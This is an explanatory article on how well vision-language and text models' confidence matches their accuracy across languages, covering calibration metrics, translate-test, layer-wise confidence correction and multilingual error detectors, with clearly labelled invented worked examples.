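# Calibration of vision-language models across languages, and the effect of translating questions into English

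## Calibration, confidence and translate-test explained

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence in its answers matches the share of them that are right. Under the usual definition, also used in *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a perfectly calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence. Many VLMs learned mostly from English text, but their users also write in languages such as Swahili, Tamil and Thai, and answers given with 80% confidence may be right less often in one language than in another. Text-only models are usually less well calibrated in other languages than in English. One popular workaround is translate-test, in which a machine translates the question into English and the model answers the translated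 question.

Suppose someone photographs a woman selling cassava at a market stall and uploads the picture to a VLM twice. The first time, they ask in English, "What is this woman selling?" The model answers "cassava" and states a confidence of 90%. The second time, they ask the same question in Swahili, "Mwanamke huyu anauza nini?" The model answers "viazi vitamu" (sweet potatoes) and again states a confidence of 90%.

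The Swahili speaker got a wrong answer that the model gave with high confidence. One such error doesn't show that the model is badly calibrated, because even a well-calibrated model gets one in ten answers wrong when it reports 90% confidence. Distinguishing bad calibration from bad luck takes many questions, asked in both languages.

In a typical VLM, an image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a language model takes in those vectors with the text of the question and writes the answer. Because a language model processes the question, measurements on text models (language models given no image) are relevant to VLMs. They aren't conclusive, though, because they don't include errors in interpreting the image.

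### Ways to read confidence

Confidence here is a number from 0 to 1 attached to an answer. Several methods can get this number from a model, and they don't always give the same result.

The most direct uses the probabilities that the model computes anyway. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. For a multiple-choice question with options $1, \dots, C$, Zhou and colleagues take the probability of the option the model picks:

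$$c = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,C\}} p_i$$

A free answer usually runs over several tokens, and then the product of their probabilities shrinks with every token added. Ten tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.35. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MLINGCONF*, a study of text models in five languages, correct for length by taking the geometric mean over the $N$ tokens of the answer $y$ to the question $x$:

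$$c(x, y) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)\right)^{1/N}$$

This gives 0.9 for the ten-token answer, but it still measures confidence in a particular wording. A model that splits its probability between "cassava" and "manioc" appears unsure, even though both answers are right.

Another way is to ask. Verbalized confidence is whatever the model states about its own certainty, in words or as a number. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind for VLMs: the model has to write down what it sees in one block and what it deduces in another, analyse its confidence in both, and finish with two scores from 0 to 10, one for vision and one for reasoning. *VL-Calibration* (2026) also has a VLM state the two separately, rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, and combines them by their harmonic mean:

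$$\Phi = \frac{2\, c_{\text{vis}}\, c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower score than an ordinary average is. With scores of 0.9 for seeing and 0.1 for reasoning, it is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5. It therefore suits a task in which a failure of either seeing or reasoning spoils the answer.

The confidence scores that models state tend to fall in a narrow range. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), text models judged how hard a passage is to read and rated their own confidence from 1 to 9, and the ratings clustered near the top of the scale. If nearly every answer is rated 8 or 9, the ratings do little to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

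Hedging words can also indicate whether an answer is likely to be correct. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a second model to score words like "probably" and "might" in the answers of 80 text models. These scores tracked correctness better than the confidence numbers the models stated or their token probabilities. The test was in English. In Swahili, the second model would also have to gauge how much doubt a speaker expresses with "labda" (perhaps).

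A third method asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "true" as the confidence score. Xue and colleagues call this p(True). It requires a second call to the model, but it avoids the problem that a correct answer can be worded in several ways, since "cassava" and "manioc" are both true of the photograph.

The last method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness switched on, and count how often each answer appears. If seven answers out of ten are "cassava", the confidence in "cassava" is 0.7. A person or a program has to decide which answers count as the same. Tao and colleagues left this method out of their experiments because it takes a lot of computation and because, in their view, it measures the model's uncertainty about the question as a whole, while they wanted its uncertainty about one particular answer.

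### What a user of a closed model can get

The maker of a closed model keeps the weights private and gives users access only through an interface. Users can always measure verbalized confidence and agreement among samples, because both require only the text of the answers. Token probabilities, and therefore p(True), are available only if the vendor provides them, and vendors have both added and removed this access.

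Google added token probabilities to its Gemini models on Vertex AI in July 2025. Dong (2025) writes in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that the feature shows the probability of the chosen token and of its top alternatives. J_Kvt, a user of Google's developer forum, later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned these probabilities but the newer models did not.

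Whether OpenAI's models returned log probabilities depended on reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's forum, quotes an error that requests to the GPT-5 series could be expected to return, which says that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted them as a confidence signal for labels got them with reasoning switched off, but lost them when the output had to follow a fixed format. For Claude, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* page warned in 2025 that the company's interface silently ignores most unsupported fields in requests written for OpenAI's software, and the Chinese version of the page lists the log probabilities field as ignored.

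Since October 2026, developers have had a better option for questions with a fixed list of answers. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release of an interface that returns bounded answers instead of prose. According to Microsoft's *Use the Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026), the developer sends a question with text, images or both, and the model gpt-6-luna returns the probability that a condition holds, or a probability for each option or score level supplied. In *Release* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes asking whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, and the API returned a probability of 0.0.

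So a user of this closed VLM can get real probabilities for a question about a photo, as long as the possible answers are known in advance. The user could also get p(True) through the same interface by sending the photo, the question and a proposed answer, and asking whether the answer is right. But gpt-6-luna is the only model behind the interface so far, so if another model proposed the answer, the probability would reflect gpt-6-luna's confidence in it rather than the other model's.

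### Measuring the match

As an invented example, suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in English and in Swahili. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the confidence it reports is always either 0.9 or 0.6.

In English, the model gives 80 answers with 0.9 confidence, of which 72 (90%) are right, and 20 with 0.6 confidence, of which 12 (60%) are right. Its accuracy and mean confidence are both 84%.

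In Swahili, the model gives 70 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 49 are right, and 30 at 0.6, of which 12 are right. Accuracy falls to 61%, but mean confidence barely changes, at $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.81$.

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, when that is positive. Here it is zero in English and 20 points in Swahili. To compare languages, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, a study of text models that return a probability for each option, use the growth in overconfidence relative to English:

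$$\text{Gap} = \Delta\text{Conf} - \Delta\text{Acc}$$

Both changes are measured from English to the other language. In the example, confidence changes by −3 points and accuracy by −23, so overconfidence grows by $-3 - (-23) = +20$ points. The growth would be zero if confidence had fallen as much as accuracy. It would also be zero for a model that was 20 points overconfident in both languages, so overconfidence in English needs to be reported alongside the growth.

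The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the distance between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the distances, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For English both distances are zero, so the ECE is 0. For Swahili it is $0.7 \times |0.7 - 0.9| + 0.3 \times |0.4 - 0.6| = 0.20$. ECE is never smaller than overconfidence, and the two are equal here because both bins are overconfident. If one bin were overconfident and the other underconfident, their errors could cancel in the mean but would still add to the ECE. Errors can also cancel within a bin, so the number of bins slightly affects the result (Du and colleagues use 15; Zhou and colleagues and Tao and colleagues use 10).

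Pooling languages hides more than binning does. Combining the 200 answers from both languages gives an ECE of 0.10, which does not accurately describe the calibration of either language.

ECE also depends on how confidence is measured, as well as on the model. On English trivia questions, Xue and colleagues measured an ECE of 10.7% for the text model Llama-3.1 using its token probabilities and 24.7% using its stated confidence. For GPT-3.5, token probabilities gave the higher ECE, at 24.4% compared with 16.5% for stated confidence. Both models are old, but the results suggest that comparing an English ECE obtained one way with a Swahili ECE obtained another would reveal very little about how calibration differs between the two languages.

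The Brier score, from 1950, does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ of each answer and its outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. English scores 0.12 and Swahili 0.26. English is perfectly calibrated but still scores above zero, because a score of zero requires a confidence of 1 on every right answer and 0 on every wrong one. The score therefore depends on both calibration and how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

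### Calibrated on average, and still bad at ranking

That something else is discrimination. Its usual measure is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the chance that the right one carries the higher confidence, counting a tie as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

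Guessing would give a value of 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. The invented model gets 0.68 in English and 0.63 in Swahili.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. ECE only compares the average confidence in each group of answers with that group's accuracy. Here all the answers fall into one group where both are 0.6, so the ECE is 0 and the model is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because identical confidence scores can't separate correct answers from wrong ones.

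Zhou and colleagues tested the text model LLaMA3 on four-option exam questions in 15 languages. Its ECE was 8.2% in Yoruba, lower than in any other language except English, and 18.2% in Spanish. But LLaMA3 answered only 27.4% of the Yoruba questions correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Its mean confidence in Yoruba was also low, at most about 36%, because mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. Despite the higher ECE in Spanish, confidence was a better guide there to which answers to double-check, with an AUROC of 72% compared with 58% in Yoruba. Tao and colleagues likewise found, in their 80 text models, that a well-calibrated model doesn't necessarily give its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones.

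The most common repair acts on calibration and mostly leaves ranking alone. A model's raw score $z_i$ for each option becomes a probability through an exponential formula, and temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number $T$ first:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. One fits $T$ on questions with known answers so that confidence comes to match accuracy. The option with the highest score stays on top whatever the $T$, so accuracy doesn't change. (Zhou and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues' work of 2017 for both this method and ECE.)

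Suppose the invented questions have four options each, and the model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the three options it rejects. Dividing the Swahili scores by about 1.7 lowers a confidence of 0.9 to 0.70, which matches the true 70% accuracy, and lowers 0.6 to 0.45, a little above the true 40%. The ECE drops from 0.20 to about 0.01. The AUROC stays at 0.63 because the answers keep the same ranking by confidence. The same division would make the model underconfident in English, lowering 0.9 to 0.70 where 90% of answers are right. A single temperature therefore can't calibrate both languages here, and Du and colleagues fit a separate one for each language.

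### Accepting some answers and passing on the rest

Ranking matters most when an application acts on confidence. In selective prediction, it accepts an answer whose confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$ and passes the rest to a person or another model. Coverage is the share of questions whose answers it accepts, and selective error is the share of wrong answers among those:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}|}{n}, \qquad \text{selective error}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : c_i \ge \tau,\ y_i = 0\}|}{|\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}|}$$

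With the threshold at 0.8, the invented model's English answers have a coverage of 80% and a selective error of 10%. In Swahili the coverage is similar, at 70%, but the selective error is 30%. No other threshold would lower this error, because even the best Swahili answers, those with a confidence of 0.9, are right only 70% of the time. An operator who accepts at most 10% errors would therefore have to pass every Swahili question to a person.

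| Invented example | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 61% |
| Mean confidence | 84% | 81% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 20 points |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Coverage at threshold 0.8 | 80% | 70% |
| Selective error at threshold 0.8 | 10% | 30% |

A threshold can fail in the opposite way, by holding back good answers. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, sent written requests to gpt-6-luna and two other closed interfaces, with no images involved, and had each pick the user's intent from 59 options. For one English request to a voice assistant for the time, gpt-6-luna chose the right option at 0.98. For the Swahili version it chose the same right option at 0.52, and for the Javanese at 0.30. With a threshold of 0.9, the application handles the English request by itself and sends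 the other two to a person, though all three answers are correct. Yao and colleagues count this kind of loss with an identity:

$$P(\text{right and passed on}) = \text{accuracy} - \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{selective error})$$

In the invented example, waste (right answers that are rejected) is 12% in both languages, from the twelve right answers given with 0.6 confidence. The languages differ only in the wrong answers that are accepted. In the voice-assistant request, all of the harm came from waste.

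### Three routes for a question in another language

When a question arrives in Swahili, an application can send it to the model in three ways.

In direct inference, the simplest method, the model receives the question in its original language. But a request has several parts, and studies differ in which parts they put in that language. In the main experiment of Yao and colleagues, only the user's message changed language. The question about it and the descriptions of the options stayed in English, as they would if a developer wrote them once for all users. Zhou and colleagues gave their text models eight worked examples in the language of the test. Both setups count as direct inference, but they could well give different confidences for the same model.

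The second route keeps the question in its original language, so the model still has the user's exact words, and tells the model to reason in English before it answers. Zhou and colleagues point to a possible reason why this helps. Studies of text models trained mainly on English suggest that their middle layers turn input from other languages into internal patterns that often resemble English, so reasoning in English may fit what the model is already doing. This route requires a model that will write out its reasoning.

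In translate-test, a translation system, or the model itself in a separate step, translates the question into English, and the model then answers the English version. If the user needs the answer in Swahili, a second step translates it back.

Translating a question about a photograph can introduce an error that doesn't arise in text tasks. The Swahili question "Anauza nini?" can mean "What is he selling?" or "What is she selling?", since the verb doesn't mark gender. A translator that is given only the text has to guess. If it writes "he" and the photograph shows a woman, the VLM receives a question that doesn't match the image. Under direct inference, the photograph would have resolved the ambiguity.

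The confidence that comes out of translate-test also refers to the English question, whether or not that is what the user asked. Suppose the translator gets 95% of questions right, and the model is right on 90% of the well-translated ones, reports 0.9 throughout, and misses all the others. The user then gets a right answer 85.5% of the time with a 0.9 attached. The model would be perfectly calibrated on good English questions, and the system as a whole would be overconfident. Whether translation helps on balance depends on whether the move to English gains more than this leak loses. (In the data of Yao and colleagues, translated requests cleared a threshold of 0.9 nearly as often as English originals.)

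### Why the questions have to be the same

These comparisons mean little if the English and Swahili questions differ. If the invented Swahili set had come from a harder exam, accuracy would have dropped for reasons unrelated to language, and a model that is overconfident on hard questions in general would have seemed overconfident specifically in Swahili. Using parallel items, which are the same questions in several languages, holds difficulty fixed. Du and colleagues matched 1,880 English items with 23,746 counterparts in 13 languages for this purpose, and excluded local exams and other unmatched tests from the comparison with English.

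Parallel items also let researchers compare languages question by question. Yao and colleagues look only at questions that a model answers correctly in both English and the other language, and measure how much more often the English version passes the threshold. Any difference can't come from the model being wrong more often in the other language.

However, the test questions match across languages only as well as they are translated. Xue and colleagues translated English test sets into Japanese, Chinese, French and Thai with GPT-4, compared all ten pairs of the five versions of each question, and dropped the question if more than two pairs differed in meaning. This removed one of 1,319 maths problems and cut the trivia questions from 2,000 to 1,238. Linguists who checked a sample of the remaining questions found nearly all of them accurate. But the filter kept the trivia questions that translate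 easily, and users' questions may be harder to translate.

Du and colleagues measured how much the choice of translator affects scores. They gave 25 text models the same items in a human translation and in a language model's translation, for 23 combinations of test and language. The models scored higher on the machine translation in all 23. On Belebele, a reading test, average accuracy was 94.1% with the human translation, 97.7% with the machine translation and 98.8% with the English original. They guess that machine translations stay closer to the English source. If so, a Swahili test that a language model translated from English would overstate how well models handle Swahili, since Swahili speakers don't write like translated English.

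Even careful human translation from English could subtly favour English. Yao and colleagues checked this by taking requests that native speakers wrote in 16 African languages and comparing each with its human translation into English. The English translations still cleared the threshold more often.

The design doesn't suit some questions. Xue and colleagues wrote a separate set about the society, geography and culture of particular countries. On those questions, the text models were most accurate, and their confidence most reliable, in the language of the country concerned. A question about what a woman is selling at a market stall in Dodoma, Tanzania, may well belong in that group, and English is a much less obvious baseline for it than for arithmetic or general science.

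## How well text models are calibrated outside English

The first measurements used encoder models, which read a text and sort it into categories instead of writing an answer. In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) trained two of them, mBERT and XLM-R, on English examples of four tasks and tested them in other languages. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, XLM-R had an ECE of 7.3% in English, 13.3% on average in the other languages and 19.1% in Swahili. ECE tended to be higher in languages that had less text in the model's original training data, and in languages whose grammar was less like that of English. Fitting a single temperature on English data cut XLM-R's average ECE in the other languages from 13.3% to 6.7%.

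Xue and colleagues tested models that write their answers. Averaged over four sets of general questions and three ways of measuring confidence, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 23% in English and between 30% and 41% in Chinese, French, Japanese and Thai, with Thai the worst. Llama-3.1 was as well calibrated in French as in English, but its ECE was 11 or 12 points higher in the other three languages. Both models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well in the other languages as in English, with AUROC between 64% and 71% in all five. On maths problems, Llama-3.1's stated confidence was worse calibrated in English, with an ECE of 50%, than in the other languages, where it was 35% to 45%.

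For their questions about particular countries, they also had the model identify the relevant culture and then answer in its language. This did slightly better than answering everything in English, with 79.5% accuracy and an ECE of 10.3% compared with 77.7% and 12.2%. GPT-4 wrote the questions, which may lean towards facts about Thailand or Japan that are easy to find in English.

### Eight model families

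Zhou and colleagues covered far more ground. They tested eight model families, at sizes from 7 to 14 billion parameters, on two sets of human-translated multiple-choice questions. MMMLU has exam questions in 15 languages, and they sampled 1,000 per language. Belebele is a reading test in 122 language variants, and they sampled 400 per variant. They read confidence from the letter of the option the model picked. The results for MMMLU were:

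| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 80.4% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% | 66.2% | 57.1% |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% | 73.8% | 63.7% |
| Phi | 20.5% | 27.1% | 71.1% | 57.4% |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 74.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | 78.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 82.3% | 73.4% |
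| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 64.7% | 56.4% |

LLaMA3 has by far the best calibration in English and the largest gap between English and the rest. Qwen3's gap is only 1.6 points, small enough to be chance. Olmo3 is the exception, with a slightly lower ECE outside English, but only because it is badly calibrated in English too. Unlike in the five languages that Xue and colleagues tested, ranking was also worse: AUROC was 6 to 16 points lower outside English for all eight models. (Du and colleagues later found poor calibration in low-resource languages in models trained specifically to return option probabilities.)

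Some of these averages include languages in which the model scored below chance, which is 25% on these four-option questions. Mistral got only 0.1% of the Bengali questions and 1.6% of the Hindi ones right, so it probably wasn't giving answers in the expected form. Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below chance, and excluding those languages nearly removes Mistral's gap. Its ECE averages 25.8% over the seven languages in which it beat 25%, less than two points above English. LLaMA3's gap remains. Only its Chinese accuracy (23.1%) was below chance, and without Chinese its average ECE outside English is still about 22%.

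LLaMA3's gap does shrink when confidence is measured differently. Scoring the full text of each option instead of its letter gave an ECE of 20.1% in English and 27.0% in other languages. Letting the model write its answer and taking the probability of the letter it wrote gave 6.7% and 12.2%. Calibration was still better in English both times, but by 5 to 7 points instead of 18.5. These two checks used only 200 questions per language, so the exact numbers are rough, but they suggest that the fivefold difference between 4.6% and 23.1% is specific to one way of measuring confidence.

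Belebele covers 122 language variants, enough for Zhou and colleagues to test whether calibration is linked to the amount of training data in each language. Meta hasn't released LLaMA3's training data, so they used each language's share of pages in a large web crawl as a stand-in. Languages with larger shares tended to have lower Brier scores, which are better (rank correlation −0.59), and higher AUROC (rank correlation 0.66). Accuracy also affects the Brier score, so part of the first correlation may reflect LLaMA3's lower accuracy in languages with smaller shares.

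ECE was much less closely related to a language's resources. It was 30% in Japanese, and 24% and 31% in the two written forms of Chinese, although all three have plenty of text online and the model answered 67% to 81% of their questions correctly. In Lao, ECE was 2.1%, lower than the 4.0% in English, but accuracy (about a third) and AUROC (60%) were both poor, as they were in Yoruba on MMMLU.

### Too little confidence or too much

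Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the size of the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, but not whether the confidence is too high or too low. In these data, some models are overconfident and others underconfident, so a worse-calibrated model isn't always an overconfident one.

LLaMA3 is underconfident outside English. In the 14 other MMMLU languages, its accuracy averaged 41.2% and its confidence averaged 34.5%. The gap was largest in Japanese, where the model got 43% of the questions right with a mean confidence of 24%. Confidence exceeded accuracy only in Yoruba and Chinese, by at most two percentage points.

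Aya, a model designed for many languages from the start, is overconfident in every language, including English. Its mean confidence on MMMLU was about 77%, while its accuracy was 49%.

In Japanese, LLaMA3 is underconfident and Aya is overconfident, so a user who relied on their confidence scores would reject correct answers from LLaMA3 and accept wrong ones from Aya. Outside English, 79% of LLaMA3's correct answers had a confidence below 0.5, compared with 26% in English. A temperature above 1 would lower both models' confidence, which would improve Aya's calibration but worsen LLaMA3's.

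The two models have similarly poor ECEs outside English (23.1% and 26.8%), but their average Brier scores differ more, at 0.23 for LLaMA3 and 0.32 for Aya. If each model had given every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy in that language, LLaMA3 would have averaged about 0.23 and Aya about 0.24. LLaMA3's confidence was therefore about as good as this simple rule, and Aya's was much worse.

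LLaMA3's highest ECE, 41.9% in Chinese, is also hard to reconcile with its accuracy of 23.1% and mean confidence of 23.2% in that language. Under the usual formula, an ECE that high with nearly equal means requires the model to be heavily overconfident on some answers and heavily underconfident on others. But Zhou and colleagues describe the confidences as clustered around 23%, which rules out such errors. The direction of LLaMA3's miscalibration is therefore better supported than its size.

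Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident can also depend on the task. The same researchers gave LLaMA3 maths problems in eight languages and had it write out its reasoning. In Bengali it solved 14% of them, and its ECE, with confidence taken from the token probabilities, was 73%. Underconfidence can account for at most 14 points of that error, because the model was right only 14% of the time. LLaMA3 was therefore very overconfident here, though it had been underconfident in its exam answers. One likely reason is that most tokens in a written solution are easy to predict from the ones before, whether or not the solution is correct.

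One confidence measure, p(True), was nearly as well calibrated in other languages as in English on those problems. It has the model judge whether its own answer is correct, and its ECE was 11.0% in English and 12.6% on average elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues consider this small gap an artefact of asking the follow-up question in English, which they think overrode any information the model had from the original language.

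The figures don't fit that explanation. Accuracy ranged from 66% in English to 14% in Bengali, so a score that ignored the language would have been far off in at least one of them. Given the low ECE in both, mean p(True) must have been at least 54% in English and at most 27% in Bengali, which means it fell as accuracy fell. Xue and colleagues, who wrote their prompts in each language, got similar results for Llama-3.1 on maths, with ECEs for p(True) between 8% and 17% in all five languages.

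The method did not work as well on trivia. In both studies, its ECE was 18% or 19% in English and averaged over 30% in the other languages. Checking a sum may be easier than checking a fact the model never learned, but neither study tested this.

### Confidence before the last layer

A language model is a stack of layers, 32 of them in the smaller LLaMA3. Each layer revises a vector for every token. After the last layer, a matrix called the output head turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become probabilities. Researchers normally measure confidence only at the last layer, but Zhou and colleagues measured it at every layer.

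They take the vector $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ that comes out of layer $\ell$ and apply the model's own output head $W$ to it, as though the model ended there:

$$\mathbf{p}_\ell = \text{softmax}(W\mathbf{h}_\ell)$$

Then they look up the answer $\hat{y}_L$ that the full model eventually gives, and record how much probability layer $\ell$ assigned to it:

$$\text{Conf}_\ell(x) = [\mathbf{p}_\ell]_{\hat{y}_L}$$

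Finally they compute the ECE for each layer, comparing that layer's confidence with whether the final answer was right.

Suppose the model answers C with a probability of 0.30 at the last layer, while layer 28 gave C a probability of 0.45. Either probability could serve as the estimate of the chance that C is right, and the aim is to find which is better. The user gets C either way, so the choice of layer changes the confidence but not the accuracy.

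In English, LLaMA3's ECE kept falling through to the last layer. In most other languages, it was lowest at layer 24 or later, then rose towards the end. Aya, which also has 32 layers, showed the same pattern from layer 26. Reading LLaMA3's confidence at layer 29 instead of layer 32 lowered ECE by more than 13 points in German and more than 16 in Hindi, but raised it slightly in English. The pattern also appeared in the other model families and in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA. On the maths problems, an earlier layer was better calibrated than the last in all seven languages other than English, on both measures that can be read layer by layer.

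*Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A LLaMA model's average ECE on Belebele was lowest around layers 10 to 17, and in later layers confidence rose faster than reliability. In both studies, the last layer is often not the best one to read confidence from, but the best layers differ.

Zhou and colleagues offer an explanation that goes beyond these measurements. Earlier research suggests that the middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages largely share. The last layers then turn it into words, and Zhou and colleagues think training has tuned this step mostly to English, which distorts the confidence for other languages. This fits with the dip occurring in the late-middle layers, where other researchers locate the shared form, and with LLaMA3, whose later training was mainly in English, having the largest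 gap. But Zhou and colleagues didn't compare models that differ only in that later training. Aya is also hard to explain this way, because it shows the same dip even though its developers prioritized many languages.

For an overconfident model, there may be a simpler explanation. Early layers usually give the eventual answer very little probability, and the last layer gives it too much. Average confidence must therefore match accuracy somewhere in between, and ECE will tend to be low there whatever the layer represents. This could explain much of Aya's dip, as well as LLaMA3's result on Bengali maths, where ECE for one measure was 66% at the last layer and 1.6% at layer 23. It doesn't explain LLaMA3's result on exam questions, where the last layer gave the answers too little probability on average.

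### LACE, a correction that uses the earlier layers

Zhou and colleagues built a correction on this finding, the Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble (LACE). For each language $k$, they take questions with known answers and find the set $G_k$ of layers with a lower ECE than the last. If there are $m_k$ such layers, the confidence for a new question is the average of theirs:

$$\text{Conf}_{\text{LACE}}(x) = \frac{1}{m_k} \sum_{\ell \in G_k} \text{Conf}_\ell(x)$$

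The model needs no retraining and its answers stay the same. An optional last step adjusts the averaged confidence for each language using temperature scaling or isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as confidence rises.

| Model | ECE, last layer | ECE, LACE | ECE, LACE and isotonic regression | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, LACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 (8 billion) | 22.4% | 6.0% | 3.1% | 64% | 73% |
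| LLaMA3 (70 billion) | 23.5% | 6.1% | 2.8% | 65% | 79% |
| Aya | 24.4% | 11.4% | 3.5% | 68% | 68% |

These gains on MMMLU come from two improvements, better layers and a separate fit for each language. The last-layer baseline used one temperature for all languages, which left the smaller LLaMA3 at 23%. A fairer baseline would have fitted a separate temperature for each language at the last layer.

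AUROC helps distinguish a better confidence signal from rescaled confidence, since rescaling within a language can't improve how confidence ranks the answers. AUROC rose considerably for both LLaMA3 models, so their earlier layers hold a better signal. It didn't change for Aya, where rescaling confidence separately for each language might have achieved most of the drop in ECE.

LACE also needs labelled questions to choose its layers, and the main results used 1,000 per language. With 500, it picked nearly the same layers, but with 100 the overlap was only about half, and a low-resource language may not have even 100. Layers chosen on Belebele lowered LLaMA3's ECE on MMMLU from 22.2% to 15.6%, a much smaller improvement than layers chosen on MMMLU itself gave. On the written-out maths problems, LACE halved ECE outside English, from 38% to 19%, but raised it in English from 15% to 18%. The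 method also requires the probabilities inside the model, which users of closed models can't get.

### Detecting wrong answers in low-resource languages

One can also train a separate detector to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is wrong, instead of correcting the model's confidence. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the performance of such detectors drops as much as that of the models when the language changes. They tested four Mistral and Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Some questions were about simple facts, such as the capital of a county. Others were multiple-choice exam questions, which had no Urdu version. The main detector was a small neural network that uses the model's activations at the first token of the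 answer to classify the answer as right or wrong. They trained it separately for each language.

The models' accuracy on capitals averaged 77% in English and about 28% in Bengali, a relative drop of 64%. The detector's AUROC fell by only 6%, from 79% in English to about 74% in Bengali. In Urdu, accuracy was 66% lower than in English and AUROC was 11% lower. Even where the models got most capitals wrong, their activations could still be used to identify unreliable answers fairly well.

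The detectors' resilience on simple factual recall mostly disappears on exam questions. In the humanities, accuracy dropped by 36% from English to Bengali and AUROC by 22%, but these drops aren't directly comparable because guessing would get 25% accuracy and 50% AUROC. Measured above those baselines, both fell by nearly 60%. On the science questions, both fell by about half.

Some of the lost accuracy on facts may not be real, either. The test counted an answer as right if it contained the exact text of the reference answer. In a manual check, this rule was correct for over 95% of English answers but only about 88% of answers in other languages. GPT-4o-mini had translated the questions and reference answers, and most of its errors were variant spellings of names, so a model could be marked wrong for spelling a Texan town differently in Bengali.

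A detector trained only on English did little better than chance in other languages. On questions about capitals, the version that uses attention scores had an AUROC of about 52% in Urdu, 54% in Hindi and 56% in Bengali. It reached 70% or 71% in all three when trained on the language itself, and 67% to 71% when trained on all five languages together. Detectors that compare several sampled answers, and so need no access to the model's internals, did worse in every language. Datta and colleagues conclude that models may encode their uncertainty even in low-resource languages. Detecting that uncertainty required the model's weights and some labelled answers in the language.

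Other internal signs of doubt seem to carry over better from English. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) used short stories to test whether Qwen3-4B expresses uncertainty when it should. In stories that called for uncertainty, the model expressed it 64% of the time in Chinese and 44% in Italian. Intervening on 20 internal features linked to uncertainty in English raised these rates to 71% and 57%, which suggests that the features don't just represent English words like "might". But Chinese and Italian both have a lot of training text, and Urdu is a harder case because it has less.

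### Newer models

Most of the models discussed so far are small, and several were out of date by 2026. On some tests, larger and newer models have nearly closed the accuracy gap between languages. In *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) gave GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 25 maths and reading questions from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, in the official translations into 43 languages. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 averaged 95.7% and Claude 96.6%. The lowest score in any language was Claude's 88% in Greek, three questions short of full marks. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 averaged 78.9% and scored below that in English, at 76.8%.

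The study measured only accuracy, but a model that is right 96% of the time can't be overconfident by more than four points on average. The 43 languages include Kazakh, Basque and Albanian, but not Swahili, Yoruba, Hindi or Bengali. The questions and their translations had also been public for years, so they may have been in the models' training data.

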